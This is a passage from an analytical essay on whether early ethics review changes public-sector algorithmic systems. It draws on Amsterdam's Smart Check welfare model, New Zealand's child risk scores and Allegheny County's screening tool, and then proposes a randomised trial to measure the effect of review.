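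A hold delays good proposals as well as bad ones. Compared with present practice, the version that continues payments would be €209,500 a month better, and the original would be €566,500 a month worse. Delaying the better version for two months would cost €419,000. If the city would otherwise have run the original for a year before stopping it, blocking it would save about €6.8 million. On those figures, the delay is worthwhile if more than about 6% of proposals are as bad as the original and the panel can recognise them. The same delay would be a waste for minor projects, so the hold should apply only to proposals that need a full discussion.

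The council's vote is the weak point, because benefit fraud is unpopular and councillors might willingly overrule the panel in public if most voters never expect to claim benefits. The city could therefore give the panel a veto over a few designs that the city names in advance, such as software that stops someone's income before a member of staff has read the file. Meta's Oversight Board has similarly limited power. Its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding, but it does not run the company. The panel could then block the automatic suspension even if the council wanted it, while the council would still decide whether the city should have a fraud model at all.

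## Whether early review changes what gets built

A panel can have good members and clear rules and still make no difference to what an organisation builds. To find out whether a panel made a difference, someone has to compare what a team proposed, what reviewers told it and what it did next. Amsterdam, New Zealand and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania have left enough public records for outsiders to attempt this.

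### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers were already doing by hand. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators could demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a real problem, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

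The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender or nationality. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the model, gives the threshold for a flag as 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. An investigation could still delay a payment.

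Before launch, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. The council thought scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The team removed some variables, including age, and carried on.

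The first test of the model went badly for applicants without Dutch nationality, at least on the measure the city had chosen:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

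The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On the third row, Dutch applicants fared worse. The team also checked its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from each nationality group, and most of the gap between those groups disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for one group could leave bias against smaller groups within it, such as migrant women.

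The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Accounts of the results conflict. Using the city's figures, Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It also found that the bias had reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city reports fewer false positives and better performance than the old method, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided one.

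Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project that November because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted to test it for about another year. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

Some of the trouble was foreseeable. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold suited to the training data was therefore likely to flag too many people in ordinary use. The Participation Council's objection did not depend on test results, because the city already knew that fraud was rare.

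Early review therefore changed the model's inputs but not the decision to build it. It may also have made the project easier to stop. The team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if the bias could not be corrected. An alderman who has accepted that condition can act on a bad result without arguing about the whole idea again. The records don't show how much of that caution came from the council's objections and how much from earlier Dutch scandals.

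### New Zealand's risk scores for children

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development commissioned a model to predict which children would have an official finding of maltreatment by age five. A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built it using the records of 57,986 children whose families had received benefits. Of the 10% of children with the highest scores, 48% later had such a finding, so the model would have been wrong about slightly more than half of the families it rated most dangerous.

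In his ethics review, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), the philosopher Tim Dare judged the model justified if the government addressed 17 recommendations. These included letting families refuse help, showing the scores only to senior trained staff, and keeping existing ways of reporting concerns. These conditions mattered, since a family that can refuse a visit has much less to fear from a false positive.

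The government had already announced in October 2012, almost a year earlier, that it would develop and trial a model, subject to a feasibility study. *Vulnerable Children*, the 2012 report on the model, lists Dare as the research team's ethics member, so he was not an outsider. But the ministry also sought other views, commissioning three ethical reviews in all and three more reviews of the main one.

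In November 2014 officials briefed a new minister, Anne Tolley, and asked her only to note progress. The briefing included a proposed two-year observational study in which researchers would score newborns and see which of them came to harm. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) recounts that Tolley thought officials meant to withhold help from children at risk. She wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", ordered the work to stop and released the briefing with her notes on it. The press reported the story in July 2015.

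Tolley had misread the plan. Dare replied that the study would not have changed the services the children received. Tolley later said she also thought that officials and academics had designed the model with little idea of local work. She could not see what a social worker would say at the door of a family with a high score, and she doubted that the public had accepted the idea. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that the outcome seems to have depended on management and consultation, not on the model's accuracy.

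In his 2013 review, Dare had identified the right problems, including public acceptance and the capacity of social services, but the ministry took the plan to a new minister before resolving them. The study she blocked would also have been the easiest way to check the model's predictions without changing how anyone treated a family.

### Allegheny County's review and what followed

Vaithianathan's team also built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county launched it in August 2016, according to a New York Times article quoted by FlowingData (2018). The published ethics review is dated April 2017, but it discusses a proposed tool, and the county says the reviewers' suggestions informed staff training before the launch.

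Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, found the tool appropriate, subject to recommendations about training, monitoring and resources. They argued that it should be judged against the mistakes call screeners already made, and saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". They also relied heavily on the county's plan to score a family only after someone had reported a concern, because scoring every child at birth would give officials no such reason to look into a family's records.

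The review had some effect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) describes three hours of staff training on the score's limits, a rule that the score should never override a worker's judgement, restricted access to scores, and contracts with two outside evaluators. The department did not accept Dare and Gambrill's request for rules on using information about relatives who were not the main concern of a call. It replied that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns because its staff could already see the same data.

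NCCPR's *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018), from a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, questioned the review itself, pointing out that Dare had written papers with Vaithianathan. It also quoted a 2017 email in which a county official described a possible second model that would score all newborns, a use Dare and Gambrill had treated as ethically different. Veale's *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling* (2019) did, however, separately examine the county's later project for babies.

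After deployment, much of the criticism concerned disability. The American Civil Liberties Union found that a family's use of mental health and other behavioural services could raise its score by up to three points on a 20-point scale, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC 17 News. A lawyer complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability (WESA, 2023). In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit over the removal of their child. NCCPR (2026) links that case to the tool, though the suit names only people as defendants.

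Dare and Gambrill discuss race at length in their nine pages but do not mention disability. A reviewer who went through the planned data sources and asked who uses each service might have noticed the gap. In the tool's defence, CSDA, the developers' research centre, reports that children whom the tool rated high-risk were much more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This suggests that the scores reflect real danger, but it doesn't show whether they are fair to disabled parents.

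### What practitioners report

Interviews with people who do this work help explain why good advice so often changes only details. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Common complaints were unclear accountability, incentives that did not reward the work, and employers that acted mainly under outside pressure. Sanna Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), found that ethics staff at technology companies struggled to get attention when product launches took priority. Companies set targets that rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff depended on. Employees who raised a problem took a personal risk.

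The tools available to these staff rarely help them question a project's purpose, because most start from the assumption that it will be built. Kawakami and colleagues cite a survey in which most toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers, and research suggesting that few organisations use such toolkits. The agencies that helped design the researchers' own guidebook planned to pilot it, but those plans are not yet evidence that it works.

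EU law has required privacy assessments for high-risk data processing since 2018, but solid evidence of their benefits remains scarce, according to *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026). The researchers interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries. Organisations often used improvised methods instead of established ones, and interviewees thought the process neglected the people whose data was at stake. Some worried that adding more kinds of assessment would exhaust everyone involved. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, so the group may not be typical.

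A newer prototype would bring in outsiders. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process in which independent assessors examine a system from its "value proposition", the stage at which a team decides what the system is for, through to monitoring after launch. It works like this:

1. The assessors establish who is responsible for what at each stage.
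2. They interview the people involved, from leaders to those the system affects.
3. They compare the work with a table of good practice.
4. They write a report with recommended improvements.

The researchers tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the process is usable and finds problems specific to each system. However, they ran both trials themselves, and they acknowledge that proving a better process causes better outcomes would take long-term research across many fields.

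### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for reviews that make decisions an organisation has already made look ethical. The timing of New Zealand's review fits that description, since the government announced its intention before commissioning the review. Allegheny County's response quoted the reviewers' most favourable sentence and set aside their request about relatives' data. De Zwart said Amsterdam had used every tool recommended in the field and still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea".

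A useful test of an early review is whether any finding could have led the reviewers to advise against the project. Dare and Gambrill wrote that it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument. A review that starts from that view will almost always approve a tool that predicts better than staff. But if officials place some children in foster care for unfair reasons, the most accurate predictor of placements can still reproduce that unfairness.

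Reviews have changed some projects and stopped others. Allegheny County's training and access rules affected how staff used the scores, and Amsterdam removed age from its model. Police in the West Midlands never used the violence model that their ethics committee rejected, and Google turned down a lending customer. More than half of the Stanford researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their project's design. A review can improve a system and also shield its owners from criticism. Better training in Allegheny County is good for families, but it also makes the county's case for the tool more persuasive.

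Dropped projects are weaker evidence for the effect of ethics review than they appear, because organisations also abandon systems for reasons that have little to do with it. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". *AI Debris* (2026) recounts from press reports that the company ended the project after deciding it could not reliably correct the bias, though a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. The tool's fault was clear without an ethics panel. Smart Check might also have been dropped without the Participation Council, since its pilot results were poor.

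### The cost of delay

The opposite complaint is that review holds up systems that would help people. Vaithianathan made this complaint about New Zealand, where the ministry's caution frustrated her because families' problems build up while they wait for help. Reimagining Social Work reports that she called it unethical to decide not to use the tool as intended. The argument returned in March 2026, when a US federal agency published a brief on the opportunities for predictive models in child welfare. FREOPP, a think tank that welcomed the brief, asks whether staff should keep making life-and-death decisions without modern analytical tools. New Zealanders were also debating such models again that month (Information for Practice's *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (2026)).

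This argument is serious because, in the randomised trial of a similar score, children whose social workers could see the score had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If another county would have achieved the same result, each year of delay means injuries that it could have prevented. But the result can't be applied to New Zealand's plan, which would have scored children whom nobody had reported.

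The accounts of these three cases contain only forecasts of the cost of delay, not measurements, and Smart Check shows how misleading forecasts can be. With projected savings of €2.4 million a year, a three-month pause for the Participation Council's objections would have cost €600,000 in lost savings, more than the city spent on the entire project. But if the journalists' analysis of the pilot is right, the model was hardly better than the caseworkers, so a pause would have cost the city almost nothing.

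The people asking for speed usually estimate the cost of delay themselves, and they do so when they know least about whether the system works. A panel should therefore multiply the promised monthly benefit by the chance that the project will deliver it. If Amsterdam had given Smart Check a one-in-four chance, the expected cost of a three-month pause would have been €150,000. A panel should give the cost of delay more weight when there is already evidence from a good trial of the same kind of system, used in the same way, that supports it.

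### Why the effect is hard to measure

Stopped projects leave few records. Smart Check is an exception because Amsterdam gave journalists code, documents and data on request. Most rejected ideas end in a meeting, and some never reach one, like the request that the West Midlands data lab was unwilling to defend before the ethics committee. Counting refusals would miss the effect of review on ideas dropped that early.

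Comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones can also be misleading. Suppose an organisation has 100 proposals and reviews the 20 riskiest. Without review, 10 of those 20 would cause serious harm, and review prevents harm in four of the 10. Of the 80 unreviewed proposals, eight cause serious harm. The harm rate is then 30% among reviewed projects and 10% among the rest, so review appears to triple the risk even though it reduced it. If careful teams volunteer for review, the comparison can instead make review look more effective than it is, because their projects would have done well without it.

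Evidence about outcomes is often missing even for finished systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector AI are still comparatively rare. The researcher Hilde Weerts points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can really only establish discrimination after it has happened. If review stops a project, nobody can observe the harm it would have done.

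It is also hard to tell which advice made the difference. Amsterdam heard from a council of benefit recipients, a digital rights advocate, privacy officials, consultants, journalists and its own data scientists, all of whom knew about the national childcare benefits scandal. The outcome might have been the same if any one of them had been absent.

### A study that could measure it

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. It would need an organisation with many proposals, such as a national government, a research funder or a large company. It could work like this:

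1. Every team files a dated description of its proposal before any review. The description names the decision, the target variable, the action that follows and the expected benefit.
2. A lottery sends half of the proposals to a panel before development starts. The other half get only the usual pre-release review.
3. A year later, assessors who don't know which proposals had early review compare each description with what the team built. They record whether the team changed the target or the action, or dropped the project.
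4. For each system in use, independent staff check a random sample of its decisions, and count the people it wrongly harmed and how long each correction took. Where a team dropped its project, they check the existing practice instead, since that also harms people.
5. The researchers record staff hours, days of delay and any benefits that arrived late.

The analysis should keep every proposal in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if its team skipped the review. Otherwise the most reluctant teams would drop out of the reviewed group and make review look more effective than it is.

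The number of proposals needed depends on what the researchers want to detect. For the usual standards, which are a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is, a rough formula is:

Proposals per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of proposals with a given outcome in the two groups. Suppose 20% of teams would change their target or action, or stop, without early review, and 40% would with it. A trial would need about 80 proposals in each group to detect that difference. To detect a fall in serious harm from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 in each. An office that receives 450 proposals a year, as Microsoft's does, could enrol enough for the smaller trial in under five months but would need almost two years for the larger one. A trial could therefore show whether early review changes designs long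 before it could show whether those changes reduce serious harm.

Leaving it to chance whether the most dangerous proposals get early review would be hard to defend. The organisation could review all of them early and use the lottery to choose between two kinds of review, such as a scored form and a full discussion. The trial would then show which kind works better for dangerous proposals, but not how either compares with no early review.

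Teams could also learn from one another. An engineer whose first proposal went to the panel might write the next one differently, even if the lottery assigned it to the other group. Assigning whole departments instead of single proposals would reduce this problem and might reveal whether review discourages bad ideas before anyone submits them. This approach would also require many more proposals, because those from the same department tend to be similar.

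The invented city has too few proposals for a trial, but its benefits office could record, before the panel meets, how likely it is to build the original design if nobody objects. Suppose the office estimates 75%, and after the review it decides to keep paying claimants during investigations. The new design is better by €776,000 a month, and the city could credit the review with 75% of that, or about €582,000. The office has to give its estimate beforehand because its staff may later sincerely believe that they would have made the change anyway.
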